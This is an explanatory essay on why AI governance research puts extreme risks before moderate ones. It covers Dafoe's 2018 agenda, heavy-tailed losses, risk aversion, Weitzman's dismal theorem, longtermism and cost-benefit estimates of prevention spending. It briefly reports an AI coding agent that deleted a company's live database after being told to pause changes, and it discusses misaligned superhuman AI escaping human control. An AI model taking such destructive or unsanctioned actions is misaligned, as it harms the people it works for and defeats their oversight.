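# Why AI governance research puts extreme risks before moderate ones: the arguments and their costs

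## What does it mean to put extreme AI risks first, and why did researchers do so?

AI governance covers the policies, norms, laws and institutions that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. The research field of the same name has too few people to study every possible harm, so time spent on one kind is time taken from another. Some harms are already common, such as fraud, biased hiring decisions and software agents that wipe a company's records. Others have never happened, and may never happen, but would kill millions of people or do lasting damage to civilisation if they did. Much of the field has chosen to study these rare and very large harms. *AI Governance* (2018), a research agenda that the political scientist Allan Dafoe wrote at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, was an early and influential statement of that choice.

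Public bodies also have to divide limited resources. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) lists the European Commission's AI Office and the national safety institutes among the bodies that must spread them over several streams of risk.

### What counts as extreme

A moderate risk is a possible harm that is serious for the people it affects but that society can absorb and recover from. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, give two recent cases. Fraudsters have used synthetic speech to pose as technical support staff and trick people into paying fees or installing malware. In July 2025, an AI agent on an online coding platform deleted a company's live database, although the user had asked it to pause code changes. The platform then quickly added safeguards, including separate databases for development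 and live use.

An extreme risk is a possible harm on the scale of mass death, civilisation-wide damage or extinction. Biological weapons are the usual example. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) warn that a major AI-assisted biological attack may be possible within months or years, and they count pandemic-scale threats among the dangers that research should address. The most severe extreme risks are existential, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. An AI system that outperformed people at almost everything and pursued goals they never intended could cause either. Because nobody could learn from such a failure, *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) treats prevention as the only workable strategy against existential risk.

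Writers differ on how severe a risk must be to count as extreme. *The AI Risk Spectrum* uses "catastrophic" for risks that affect about 10 per cent of the world's population, some 800 million people, and still allow recovery. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, gives more than one million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses as examples of a catastrophic outcome. A rich economy could absorb a $100 billion loss, so a purely financial catastrophe by this standard might still be a moderate harm. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind decline to set a number. They exclude harms that happen regularly, such as self-driving car crashes, include the permanent destruction of humanity, and leave society to judge everything in between. An author who calls catastrophe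 likely may therefore mean a far smaller event than one who calls it remote.

To compare a rare large harm with a common small one, analysts often use expected loss. They multiply the size of each possible loss by its probability and add the results. Suppose a technology carries a 10 per cent chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people and a 0.1 per cent chance of a disaster that kills 10 million. The accident contributes 100 expected deaths and the disaster 10,000, so the disaster makes up about 99 per cent of the total even though it is a hundred times less likely. But if the chance of disaster is one in a million, it contributes only 10 expected deaths, a tenth of what the accident does. The ranking therefore depends on a probability that nobody can calculate from past records, because the disaster has not yet happened.

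### Two choices in one preface

Dafoe's agenda begins with disclaimers, the first of which concerns its focus on extreme risks. In it, Dafoe makes two choices and gives different reasons for each.

One choice is to study risks more than opportunities. In the preface, Dafoe mentions "several reasons" for this and names three. Anticipating risks is often more time-sensitive, and markets are often less likely to deal with them. Many people are also loss averse, meaning they give a loss more weight than an equal gain, so preventing risks brings substantial gains in welfare.

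The other choice is to study extreme risks more than moderate and small ones. Dafoe's only reason for this is that the agenda addresses "scholars, policymakers, and philanthropists who prioritize addressing extreme stakes". Dafoe mentions many people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money, and people at the institutions Dafoe's group collaborated with. This is a good reason to focus a document for that audience on extreme risks, but it gives other readers no reason to share the priority, and Dafoe does not claim that it does. In the same disclaimer, Dafoe warns that the focus need not imply that extreme dangers from advanced AI are highly probable, or that extreme risks are the most important ones.

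Each of the three reasons for putting risks before opportunities also supports putting extreme risks before moderate ones only if it applies more strongly to extreme harms, so each needs to be tested separately on this second choice. People weigh losses heavily, but a pensioner tricked out of her savings by a cloned voice has suffered a loss too, so loss aversion alone favours protecting her as well as preventing a pandemic. Markets may also neglect moderate harms, since a firm may have little commercial reason to protect job applicants from a biased screening tool. Moderate harms can also be urgent, because a harmful product can spread to millions of users before a regulator has looked at it.

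In practice, an organization can also make one choice without the other. In *Risks and Opportunities from Artificial Intelligence*, the Global Priorities Institute proposes research on both the largest-scale risks and the largest-scale opportunities, from human extinction to a utopian world. It makes Dafoe's second choice, to focus on extremes, but not his first, to focus on harms. A consumer protection agency that pursues online fraud makes only the first, since the harms it concentrates on are moderate.

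Elsewhere in the agenda Dafoe comes closer to a substantive case. In the abstract, Dafoe describes the consequences of AI as plausibly large enough, and near enough, to dwarf other global concerns. In the introduction, Dafoe calls these possibilities strikingly neglected, partly because so much of the harm would fall on the whole world and on later generations, and infers that there is a high-leverage opportunity to help. Size, neglect and leverage together make an argument, but Dafoe is comparing AI with other global problems. Someone could accept that AI deserved far more attention than it received in 2018 and still not know how to divide that attention among the harms AI might do. In a later disclaimer, Dafoe says that the agenda deliberately gives no strong advice about which work to prioritise, and that researchers should specialise according to their comparative advantage, interest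 and insight.

### The four sources of catastrophic risk

Dafoe motivates the agenda with a scenario. In a year's time a leading AI laboratory concludes that one big push would probably give it superhuman capabilities in strategic domains within 6 to 24 months. The domains might include cyber-operations, persuasion, military strategy or AI research itself. The problem of AI governance is to prepare for that moment and for the other high-stakes consequences of advanced AI. Dafoe then names four sources of catastrophic risk:

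- Robust totalitarianism. Lie detection, social manipulation, autonomous weapons and ubiquitous sensors could move power away from the public and towards elites, especially leaders, and could make democracies easier to capture.
- Great-power war, possibly nuclear. AI could create an extreme first-strike advantage, or shift the balance of power so sharply that a state attacks to prevent its own decline. It could also speed up a crisis beyond what humans can manage, so that war begins inadvertently.
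- Superhuman AI systems whose goals do not fully match human values, leading to extinction or some other permanent loss. Dafoe thinks this risk is probably much greater if laboratories and countries are racing, because safety work plausibly takes time and resources.
- Erosion of values through competition. Each actor repeatedly has to choose between what it ultimately cares about and what would keep it powerful and wealthy. This can happen even if the world escapes the three acute dangers.

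Only the third source requires a machine with the wrong goals. The other three could arise from systems that do exactly what their owners want, which helps explain why Dafoe treats them as a matter for political science and institutional design as well as engineering. The agenda also lists job displacement and inequality, which often count as moderate risks, among the challenges for domestic politics.

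Dafoe describes all four as negative externalities, meaning harms that fall on people other than those who cause them. A laboratory that skips a safety test to launch sooner, for example, collects the revenue while strangers share the danger. The label also fits moderate harms such as voice-cloning fraud, whose victims had no part in making the technology. But Dafoe adds that these particular externalities are hard to manage because they may be extreme in size, are complex and hard to predict, and spill across borders and generations. Dafoe therefore concludes that the right institutions, including norms and political arrangements, are plausibly close to both necessary and sufficient for addressing the risks, and suggests that without them perhaps only a technical miracle would be enough.

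### Which later authors argue for the focus, and which assume it

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) credits the 2018 agenda with helping to define and shape the young field. Since then, several authors have defended the focus on extreme risks with reasons that do not depend on who the reader is, while others have continued to take that focus as a starting point.

Dafoe returned to the question in *AI Governance: Overview and Theoretical Lenses*, the opening chapter of *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*, edited by Bullock, Chen and colleagues. The chapter presents the four sources as "clusters", with some changes. The first now starts from inequality and social turbulence. A falling share of income for labour, winner-take-most job markets and polarised communication could destabilise a society and open the way to authoritarian rule, so harms that look moderate one at a time could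 together lead to an extreme one. Dafoe also gives a new reason for the focus, which is that attention to extreme and existential risks can help ensure that the field "invests adequately in avoiding worst case outcomes". This argument is real but modest, because an adequate investment might still be a small part of the whole. Dafoe recommends "scalable governance" for the immediate future, meaning work on pressing problems that will also be relevant to extreme ones later.

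*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024), published in *Science*, argues more forcefully from scale: the risks are so large that being unprepared would do far more harm than preparing too early. It notes that societies took decades to acknowledge and confront climate change, and warns that decades could be too long for AI. This argument compares early and late action on a large danger, without comparing that danger with a smaller one. The paper also rejects the idea that anyone must choose between them. It says that misinformation and algorithmic discrimination are already evident, and that present and emerging risks often share mechanisms and solutions. Its list of research problems includes methods for reducing bias.

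The argument most relevant to Dafoe's second choice comes from Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind, including Dafoe himself. For most risks, they recommend a strategy they call "observe and mitigate", in which a developer releases a technology in stages and watches for trouble through monitoring, incident reports and rewards for people who find faults. Stricter measures follow once real problems appear, and can target those problems precisely. Regulating earlier can backfire, and they cite the deregulation of American airlines, which brought large economic benefits without making flying less safe. The strategy fails for severe harms because the first problem observed might be the disaster itself. They give the example of Manhattan Project scientists, who worried that a nuclear weapon might ignite the atmosphere and had to rule this out by theoretical analysis before any test. For this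 reason they limit their agenda to severe risks, while stating that other risks are important too. Their argument explains why severe risks need research in advance, but not how much of it they should get when moderate harms compete for the same money.

Philosophers have offered two further reasons. In its research agenda, the Global Priorities Institute points to the possible effects of AI on humanity's long-term future. It adds that ordinary cost-benefit reasoning might also justify a focus on the largest risks, even for people who do not care mainly about the distant future. The institute does not develop either argument in the agenda. It also lists which AI risks deserve priority as a research question, and says that even an accurate model of a catastrophe would not settle whether preventing it should come first.

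By contrast, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, mostly assumes that extreme risks should come first. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) name four core risks: loss of control over AI, misuse by malicious or incautious actors, war between great powers, and a lasting lock-in of harmful values or conditions, such as a global authoritarian regime. The list is close to Dafoe's, but it adds misuse and leaves out the slow erosion of values. They judge four possible futures, and organise about 400 research questions, by how well each would help the world avoid these outcomes. They do not weigh extreme harms against moderate ones. They believe that AI development is highly likely to lead to catastrophe on its default course, and they refer readers to earlier work, including the *Science* paper, for the argument that misaligned systems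 would escape control. Their focus depends on a high probability of disaster, which Dafoe said in his disclaimer the 2018 agenda need not imply, so a reader who doubts that probability has much less reason to accept their priority.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* takes a position between these two. It supports continued research into loss of control because the evidence is uncertain, and holds that governance cannot rest on probability estimates alone. It argues that nobody can be sure safety research has time to mature, because research on AI capabilities has far more money, moves faster and meets less institutional friction. This is a response to some people's inference that there is time because no catastrophic demonstration has occurred. The argument supports continuing one line of research, and would hold even for someone who put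 moderate harms first.

*What Is AI Safety?* (2025) criticizes the habit of assuming this focus. It describes a "Catastrophic Conception" of the field, under which researchers rank projects by their expected contribution to preventing catastrophic harms from future systems. It argues that projects on present or smaller harms then lose priority before anyone has compared their merits, and that researchers overlook the continuities between catastrophic risks and lesser ones. This objection is strongest against a community that applies such a rule to all its work, and weaker against one agenda among many. The literature review *Advanced AI governance* also shows that the field is less strictly defined than the criticism might suggest. The review counts research as relevant if it helps answer some part of the governance puzzle, whether or not it concerns extreme risks.

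Research agendas from 2025 and 2026 mix extreme and moderate risks. GovAI's annual report for 2025 mentions studies of the data governments need about AI's economic effects and a study of which capabilities would heighten biological risks. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, gives its research institute four subjects: economic diffusion, threats and resilience, the behaviour of AI systems in the wild, and AI-driven research and development. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues include child safety, mental health and the reliability of commercial agents as well as biological weapons and loss of control, and rank neither group above the other. Although they cover only technical research, they judge the science on child safety and image-based abuse comparatively mature and see standards and adoption as the main obstacle, which matters for governance too. If they are right, an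 urgent moderate harm may need enforcement more than new research, and a research agenda might reasonably concentrate elsewhere without treating the harm as unimportant.

The *International AI Safety Report* began after the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, narrowed its scope to "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and dropped the bias, privacy, copyright and environmental questions that the 2025 edition had addressed. They did so because uncertainty is high at the frontier, which makes careful analysis especially valuable there, and because other bodies, including a United Nations scientific panel, are assessing the broader concerns. Neither reason is that the omitted harms matter less. The new scope also depends more on how new a risk is than on how large it is, since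 the report still covers scams and effects on the labour market. This division of labour works only as long as other bodies do assess the omitted harms.

Qiao and colleagues match the response to how urgent a harm is, how widely it could spread and how hard it would be to reverse, instead of ranking all harms in a single order. They recommend prompt containment for harms that occur often and spread fast, and long monitoring with early adjustment for effects that build up slowly, as in employment and education. Where damage could be wide and difficult to undo, they say developers should test for dangerous capabilities before release, set thresholds in advance and keep the means to shut a system down. They consider crime, false information and failures of critical systems the most pressing concerns now, but recommend forward-looking assessment of catastrophic risks because researchers understand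 too little about what would trigger them. For example, their scheme would give priority to voice-cloning fraud in emergency response and to a possible pandemic weapon in testing before a model's release.

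## Is a rare extreme loss worse than frequent moderate losses that add up to the same?

A disaster that kills a million people once every thousand years causes an average of 1,000 deaths a year. Measured by expected loss, it is as bad as accidents that kill 1,000 people every year. Someone might still prevent the disaster first for several reasons, which people often conflate. First, the totals may not be equal in practice, because the largest events can account for most of the long-run losses. Second, one large loss may do more harm than several smaller ones that add up to the same total. A third reason applies only to permanent losses, above all extinction. Each reason covers a different set of risks and needs different evidence.

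### When the largest events make up most of the total

Losses have a heavy-tailed distribution when a few very large events account for much of the total. The standard example is a power law, in which the chance that an event exceeds size x is roughly proportional to 1/x^ζ, where ζ is called the tail index. The lower ζ is, the more slowly this chance falls as x increases. The table compares three imaginary worlds, each with exactly one disaster that kills a million people.

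| Deaths per event | Events 3 times rarer at each step | Events 10 times rarer at each step | Events 30 times rarer at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 27 events, 27,000 deaths | 1,000 events, 1 million deaths | 27,000 events, 27 million deaths |
| 10,000 | 9 events, 90,000 deaths | 100 events, 1 million deaths | 900 events, 9 million deaths |
| 100,000 | 3 events, 300,000 deaths | 10 events, 1 million deaths | 30 events, 3 million deaths |
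| 1,000,000 | 1 event, 1 million deaths | 1 event, 1 million deaths | 1 event, 1 million deaths |
| Largest event's share of all deaths | 71% | 25% | 2.5% |

All three worlds follow a power law, with tail indices of about 0.5, 1 and 1.5, but a single disaster causes most of the deaths only in the first. Each larger class of events adds more to the total than the class before it if the index is below 1, and less if it is above 1. A harm can therefore have a heavy tail without its extreme cases mattering most.

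One extreme war can kill more people than many moderate wars combined. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (2025) uses a record of 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. The median war killed 7,900 people in battle, while the Second World War killed 16.6 million, about as many as 2,100 median wars combined. For the larger wars, the fitted curve implies a tail index of about 0.53. *Toward a Unified Understanding of Casualty Distributions in Human Conflict* (2019) reports a range from earlier studies that corresponds to 0.5 to 0.7. At those values, wars ten times as deadly are only three to five times rarer.

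With a tail this heavy, a short record gives a poor estimate of the average. *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015) covers 565 conflicts over two thousand years and finds that average casualties look infinite. The true average must be finite, since a war cannot kill more people than are alive, but one future war could still change the estimate drastically. The paper supports the view that the long peace after 1945 may be a sampling accident rather than a lasting change.

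Pandemics also range widely in size, and the 1918 influenza may have killed 50 to 100 million people. *COVID-19*, a statistical study of that pandemic, found pronounced heavy tails in countries' daily infections and deaths. But the study covers only one pandemic, so it provides little evidence about how often much larger ones occur.

The war data cannot show whether AI harms follow such a pattern. Some might, since Dafoe's 2018 agenda includes war between great powers among its dangers, and an AI-assisted biological attack could spread as a natural pandemic does. Voice-cloning fraud and biased hiring work differently, because one victim's loss does not usually make the next victim's worse. Fitting a power law to the AI incidents recorded so far would also mean extending it to events millions of times larger, on the assumption that the same process produces both. But a system that escaped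 human control would cause harm through a different process than a telephone scam does.

If losses have a heavy-tailed distribution, we have reason to expect extreme losses to add up to more than moderate ones. But the heavy tail gives no reason to prevent extreme losses first when the two totals are equal.

### Why a deeper loss costs more welfare

A family that loses 5 per cent of its income can cancel a holiday, while one that loses half may be unable to pay the rent. The larger loss is ten times the size but probably more than ten times as bad. Economists often represent this with a utility function that has constant relative risk aversion:

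u(c) = c^(1−γ) / (1−γ) if γ ≠ 1, and u(c) = ln c if γ = 1

Here c is consumption, u is welfare and γ is the degree of risk aversion. When a person's consumption doubles, the value of an extra dollar falls to half if γ is 1 (log utility), a quarter if γ is 2, and an eighth if γ is 3.

Suppose a society faces a 10 per cent chance of losing 5 per cent of its consumption, a 1 per cent chance of losing 50 per cent, or a 0.56 per cent chance of losing 90 per cent. The expected loss is 0.5 per cent of consumption in each case. The table shows the expected loss of welfare, converted to a percentage of consumption at the value a unit of consumption has today.

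| Risk aversion (γ) | 10% chance of losing 5% | 1% chance of losing 50% | 0.56% chance of losing 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log utility) | 0.51 | 0.69 | 1.28 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 3 | 0.54 | 1.50 | 27.5 |

When the expected losses are equal, a chance of losing half reduces expected welfare by about 1.4 times as much as a chance of losing 5 per cent under log utility, 1.9 times as much when the coefficient of risk aversion, γ, is 2, and 2.8 times as much when γ is 3. These differences are small compared with disagreements over how likely an AI catastrophe is. If two forecasters' probabilities differ tenfold, that matters more than the choice of γ. Risk aversion dominates the comparison only when people stand to lose nearly everything.

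The formula depends on how much each person loses, not on whether others lose at the same time. If fraudsters are certain to take half the consumption of 1 per cent of the population, the average welfare loss is the same as from a 1 per cent chance that everyone loses half. A harm that is moderate for society can ruin its victims, so diminishing marginal welfare is a reason to protect them too.

A society can insure against moderate risks by taking half a per cent from everybody to compensate the unlucky 1 per cent, which turns a few deep losses into many shallow ones. It cannot do this when everyone is ruined together. Zeckhauser (1996) makes a similar point in *The Economics of Catastrophes* about nuclear war, against which neither insurance nor legal liability would have worked. Diminishing marginal welfare therefore favours work on extreme risks to the extent that societies do compensate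 the victims of moderate ones. Compensation may not reach them all, since someone rejected by a biased screening tool, for example, may never learn that they have a claim.

*Rare Disasters, Asset Prices, and Welfare Costs* (Barro, 2009) estimates that society would willingly give up about 20 per cent of GDP every year to eliminate rare disasters. The estimate uses a risk aversion of 3 to 4, a level the paper finds consistent with observed returns on shares and safe assets. The welfare cost of ordinary economic fluctuations is much smaller, though still important. The 20 per cent includes the disasters' average losses as well as the extra weight that risk aversion gives them, so it does not measure the effect of risk aversion alone.

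The disasters that economists study in this way are also much milder than those at the centre of AI governance. *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus, 2010) summarises a related study by Barro and three colleagues of 24 relatively developed countries over a century. The average disaster cut consumption by 30 per cent and lasted six and a half years. This evidence supports giving wars and depressions more weight than recessions. An economist who applies it to the collapse of civilisation has to extend the welfare curve to losses that no modern economy has suffered.

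### The dismal theorem and the replies to it

Weitzman's *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) showed how unstable the calculation can become at that extreme. Suppose consumption growth follows a normal distribution, under which extreme outcomes are vanishingly rare, but the distribution's spread is unknown. Analysts must estimate the spread from limited observations, few of which are disasters, so they cannot rule out a wide spread. When they allow for this uncertainty, the normal distribution becomes a Student-t distribution, whose tails follow a power law.

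Weitzman then combined this tail with constant relative risk aversion. If a collapse is measured by the growth rate of consumption, its probability falls only as a power of its size, while the value of an extra unit of consumption to the survivors rises exponentially. The value eventually rises faster than the probability falls, so there is no upper limit on how much society should give up today for one guaranteed unit of future consumption. Weitzman called this the dismal theorem.

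An infinite answer can't guide action, so Weitzman set a minimum level of consumption based on how much society would pay to reduce the risk of its own destruction. This amount resembles the value of a statistical life, which is the sum governments assign to preventing one expected death. If γ is 2, the minimum is 1 per cent of current consumption when this amount is 100 times consumption per person, and 0.1 per cent when it is 1,000 times. The minimum makes the answer finite, but the answer still grows without limit as this amount rises, and nobody knows the right amount for a whole civilisation.

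The theorem's most important condition for setting priorities is that the possible losses have no known ceiling. Weitzman notes that the tail matters less when a risk touches only a small part of a society's assets, because this limits the damage. Online fraud is limited in this way, but the loss of control over a superhuman AI system may not be. On this reasoning, poor data about a risk with no known ceiling are a reason to take it more seriously.

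Nordhaus replied that the theorem needs very strong assumptions, including that welfare falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. A society with such preferences would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of a collision were 1 in 10^1,000,000. Real societies tolerate tiny risks of destruction when removing them would be ruinously expensive. If destruction is extremely bad but not infinitely bad, a low enough probability makes the risk negligible.

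The theorem also requires a heavy enough tail. In Nordhaus's simplified version, risk aversion must be greater than one plus the tail index of the losses. Nordhaus tested this on the output of 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. For all declines above 15 per cent, the tail index was about 4.2, so risk aversion would have to exceed 5. For declines above 70 per cent, the index was about 2.4, which would lower the threshold to about 3.4, within the range Barro used. But that estimate has a wide margin of error, and the most extreme observations all came from Liberia. These data make the theorem less likely to apply, but do not rule it out. They are also an imperfect guide to a global catastrophe, because a collapsing country can still trade with others and receive aid.

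Nordhaus also points out that the theorem describes how bad the prospects are without addressing how much any policy would improve them. If nothing could stop the worst asteroids, their size would have no bearing on what to do. Similarly, AI governance researchers deciding which risks to work on need to know how much their work would lower each risk, as well as how large the risk is.

In *Testing the Dismal Theorem*, Anthoff and Tol (2021) tested Weitzman's claim statistically. They estimated the tail index of the social cost of carbon, which is the damage from a small increase in emissions, in three widely used climate models. An index below 1 would mean that the average does not exist, as the theorem implies. Two models gave thin tails, although one of them sets upper and lower limits on its uncertain inputs. The third gave an index below 1 when the discount rate was low. They also could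 not reject the theorem using a survey of 2,786 published estimates.

Climate economists thus disagree about the tail even with decades of models to draw on. Nordhaus also lists "robotic enslavement" among the possible events that justify careful attention to tails. But people who forecast AI risk have a much shorter record, and no evidence as firm as the Antarctic ice cores from which Nordhaus derived an upper limit on warming.

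### When the loss is counted in lives

The diminishing marginal welfare of consumption cannot show whether a rare extreme loss is worse than a certain smaller one when the losses are deaths, as they would be in the worst AI outcomes. The expected number of deaths is about 80 million whether 1 per cent of the world's population is certain to die or there is a 1 per cent chance that everyone dies. If nobody knows who the victims will be, each person also faces the same 1 per cent risk in both cases.

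Stefánsson's *Catastrophic Risk* discusses a definition by Keeney under which a one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths is "more catastrophic" than one certain death. The definition does not establish that the first is worse. People who maximise expected utility weigh an outcome only by how bad and how likely it is, so they give it no extra weight for crossing some threshold of catastrophe.

Zeckhauser regards the extra concern for concentrated deaths as a mistake and calls it the "catastrophe mentality". Americans saw a catastrophe when 130 people died in an airliner crash near Pittsburgh in 1994, but not in the thousand or so road deaths of the same week. Many people do feel this extra concern, so whether a government should respect it is a separate question.

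A better reason to treat concentrated deaths as worse is that, as Stefánsson notes, some losses destabilise the society in which they happen. A country that loses 1 per cent of its people still has working hospitals and courts, while one that loses half at once may not, and the breakdown would kill more people. This is a claim about consequences, so it needs evidence for each kind of disaster. It also means that the original comparison was incomplete, because the expected total should include these further deaths.

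Concern for equality can support the opposite conclusion. If 1 per cent of people die for certain, a minority bears the whole loss, whereas extinction would affect everyone equally. Stefánsson therefore describes a possible conflict between avoiding catastrophe and promoting equity.

### What extinction takes from later generations

Survivors can rebuild after a lesser disaster, but extinction prevents every later generation from existing. Nick Bostrom's well-known calculation of that loss, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), assumes that the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, each of whom lives for about a century. That gives 10^16 future lives, so lowering the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point would save 100 million lives in expectation. The expected loss from a 1 per cent chance of extinction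 is 80 million present lives, the same as if 1 per cent of people were certain to die, plus 100 trillion future lives on Bostrom's figures.

Toby Ord argues in *The Precipice* (2020) that humanity is passing through an unusually dangerous period and could achieve lasting safety if it survives. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill argue more broadly in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* that, in the most important choices people face today, the best options are those with close to the best effects on the far future.

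This argument assumes it is a loss when people who could have lived never exist. Someone who thinks only harms to actual people matter can reject it, however large the numbers. The argument also applies only to existential risks. A pandemic that killed 800 million people and allowed recovery would be extreme by most definitions, but it would get extra weight only to the extent that it made a permanent loss more likely.

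One objection in the philosopher David Thorstad's *Three Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk* is that calculations like Bostrom's concern the total risk over a vast period, while people today can mainly affect the risk in the near future. A billion years is ten million centuries. For humanity to have even a one in 100 million chance of surviving that long, the average risk per century would have to be below about two in a million, and no single project today could secure that.

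Thorstad also objects that the calculations ignore background risk, the danger that humanity survives one threat and then dies from another. In a simple model, each century that humanity survives has value v, and every century carries the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is then v(1−r)/r. Reducing this century's risk by a fraction f adds f × v, whatever the size of r. If the risk is 20 per cent per century, the future is worth four centuries of value, and cutting this century's risk to 18 per cent raises this to 4.1. The gain of a tenth of a century is still very large, but far smaller than Bostrom's figure. Even removing this century's risk entirely would add only one century of value. Finally, Thorstad objects that future populations may be far below the number the planet could support, since birth rates are falling.

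Longtermists can reply with Ord's claim that the present danger is temporary. If the risk is 20 per cent this century and 0.01 per cent in every later one, cutting this century's risk to 18 per cent adds 200 centuries of value, 2,000 times as much as before. Thorstad doubts there is good reason to expect such a steep fall. The astronomical value of preventing extinction therefore depends on a forecast about the safety of distant centuries and on the moral claim that future lives count.

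### Growth against extinction

Risk aversion affects how much extinction risk is acceptable when the reward is greater wealth. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), a working paper published in a journal in 2024, models this trade-off. In the simplest version of the model, AI raises economic growth to 10 per cent a year, and each year of using it carries a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone. Society should keep using AI until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because the growth rate is ten times the yearly risk. In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is currently worth about six times a year's consumption.

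People who are already well off gain little from extra goods compared with extra years in which to enjoy them. How much richer people must become before the ratio reaches ten depends on γ. Under log utility (γ = 1), consumption has to rise 55-fold, which takes 40 years, and the chance of extinction over that time adds up to about 33 per cent. If γ is 2, society should stop after four and a half years, when consumption has risen by 57 per cent and the accumulated risk is about 4 per cent. If γ is 3, the accumulated risk is about 2 per cent.

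The results are just as sensitive to the assumed danger. If the yearly risk is 2 per cent instead of 1, society should not use the AI at all, even under log utility. Jones calls both risk figures "completely made up" and, according to Stanford GSB Insights (2024), cautions that none of the results are predictions or recommendations.

In a second version, society takes a single chance of extinction when it adopts AI. The table gives the highest risk worth accepting.

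| Risk aversion (γ) | Growth of 10% a year | Growth of 10% and half the mortality rate | Immediate infinite consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (close to log utility) | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

In the slides *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Jones (2025) summarises the cutoff as "2% or less" for a γ of 2 or 3, which is lower than the working paper's figure for a γ of 2. At these values, even infinite consumption hardly raises the acceptable risk, because welfare approaches a ceiling as people grow richer. A fall in mortality raises the acceptable risk sharply, because that ceiling does not apply to extra years of life.

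These figures bear more directly on Dafoe's choice between risks and opportunities than on the choice between extreme and moderate risks. But because the model counts a death from cancer and a death from AI equally, it also implies that a moderate AI harm matters as much as an extinction risk with the same expected number of deaths. Jones acknowledges that the model treats the death of 10 per cent of the population as equal to a 10 per cent chance of extinction. Many people would consider extinction worse, and would accept less risk.

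Giving more weight to later generations does not always lower the acceptable risk in the model. If AI brings only wealth, the acceptable risk falls towards zero as the future counts for more. If AI also halves mortality, the acceptable risk can exceed 90 per cent, because later generations also live longer. In Jones's simpler example, the same number of people are born each year and AI doubles their lifespan. The population then doubles, and someone who wants to maximise total welfare would accept up to a 50 per cent chance of extinction. All these calculations assume that society must take the risk now or forgo the benefits. Jones notes that if safety research could lower the risk, it might be better to delay until no further reduction was possible.

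## How much is it worth spending to prevent an AI catastrophe?

If safety research can lower the risk of an AI catastrophe, governments have to decide how much to spend on it rather than on safer roads or more hospital beds. Economists compare such uses by putting a price on small changes in the risk of death. Two recent calculations apply this method to extreme risks, and both support heavy spending without relying on the longtermist argument about later generations.

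### The value of a statistical life

Government agencies begin with how much people would pay to lower their risk of dying this year by a small amount, often one in 10,000. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley describe two ways to find out. Researchers can ask people directly, or they can observe behavior, such as how much people spend on smoke alarms and bicycle helmets, or how much extra pay they get for servicing a nuclear reactor. American agencies rely mainly on wages, while European agencies tend to use surveys.

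Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,180 to avoid a one in 10,000 chance of death. Together they would pay $11.8 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. The value of a statistical life is then $11.8 million. The US Department of Transportation used this as its main figure for 2021, with a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million. An agency considering a safety rule multiplies the expected number of deaths prevented by this value, discounts benefits that arrive later, and compares the result with the rule's cost.

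The figure describes how people trade money against small risks, and it becomes less reliable for large ones. Someone who would pay $1,180 to avoid a one in 10,000 risk cannot pay $1.18 million to avoid a one in ten risk. A calculation about catastrophe therefore has to consider only small changes in risk or account for the limits on what people can pay.

### A $400 billion package against three dangers

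Shulman and Thornley take the first course. They consider catastrophes that would kill at least 5 billion people, and a package of measures that the US government could fund for a decade. Against pandemics, it includes prototype vaccines, better protective equipment, safer laboratories and a network that monitors wastewater for new pathogens. Against nuclear war, it includes taking missiles off hair-trigger alert and keeping AI out of nuclear command systems. Against AI disasters, it includes research on safety and governance. They expect the package to cost less than $400 billion and to cut the decade's risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. The calculation then runs as follows:

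1. The world will have fewer than 9 billion people, so each American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe is at least 5/9.
2. A cut of 0.1 percentage points in the risk of catastrophe lowers each American's risk of death by at least 0.055 points.
3. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
4. At $7 million each, the bottom of the official range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
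5. If the whole benefit arrives only after ten years, a discount rate of 7 per cent a year reduces it to $646 billion.

The benefit is about 1.6 times the cost. Roughly 80 per cent of the benefit, or $517 billion, goes to Americans who are already alive, so the package passes a cost-benefit test even if the government counts only benefits to them.

The value of life and the discount rate come from official guidance, but the cut in risk is Shulman and Thornley's judgement. They imagine a huge number of worlds that differ in whatever we are uncertain about, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one world in 1,000. They call this a low bar but don't fully defend it. Their best estimate is five times higher. The table shows how the result changes with these inputs, including a cut in risk a tenth of their minimum.

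| Cut in the decade's risk | With a $7m value of life and 7% discounting | With an $11.8m value of life and 3% discounting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 points | $65bn, 0.16 times the cost | $161bn, 0.4 times the cost |
| 0.1 points | $646bn, 1.6 times the cost | $1.6tn, 4 times the cost |
| 0.5 points | $3.2tn, 8 times the cost | $8.1tn, 20 times the cost |

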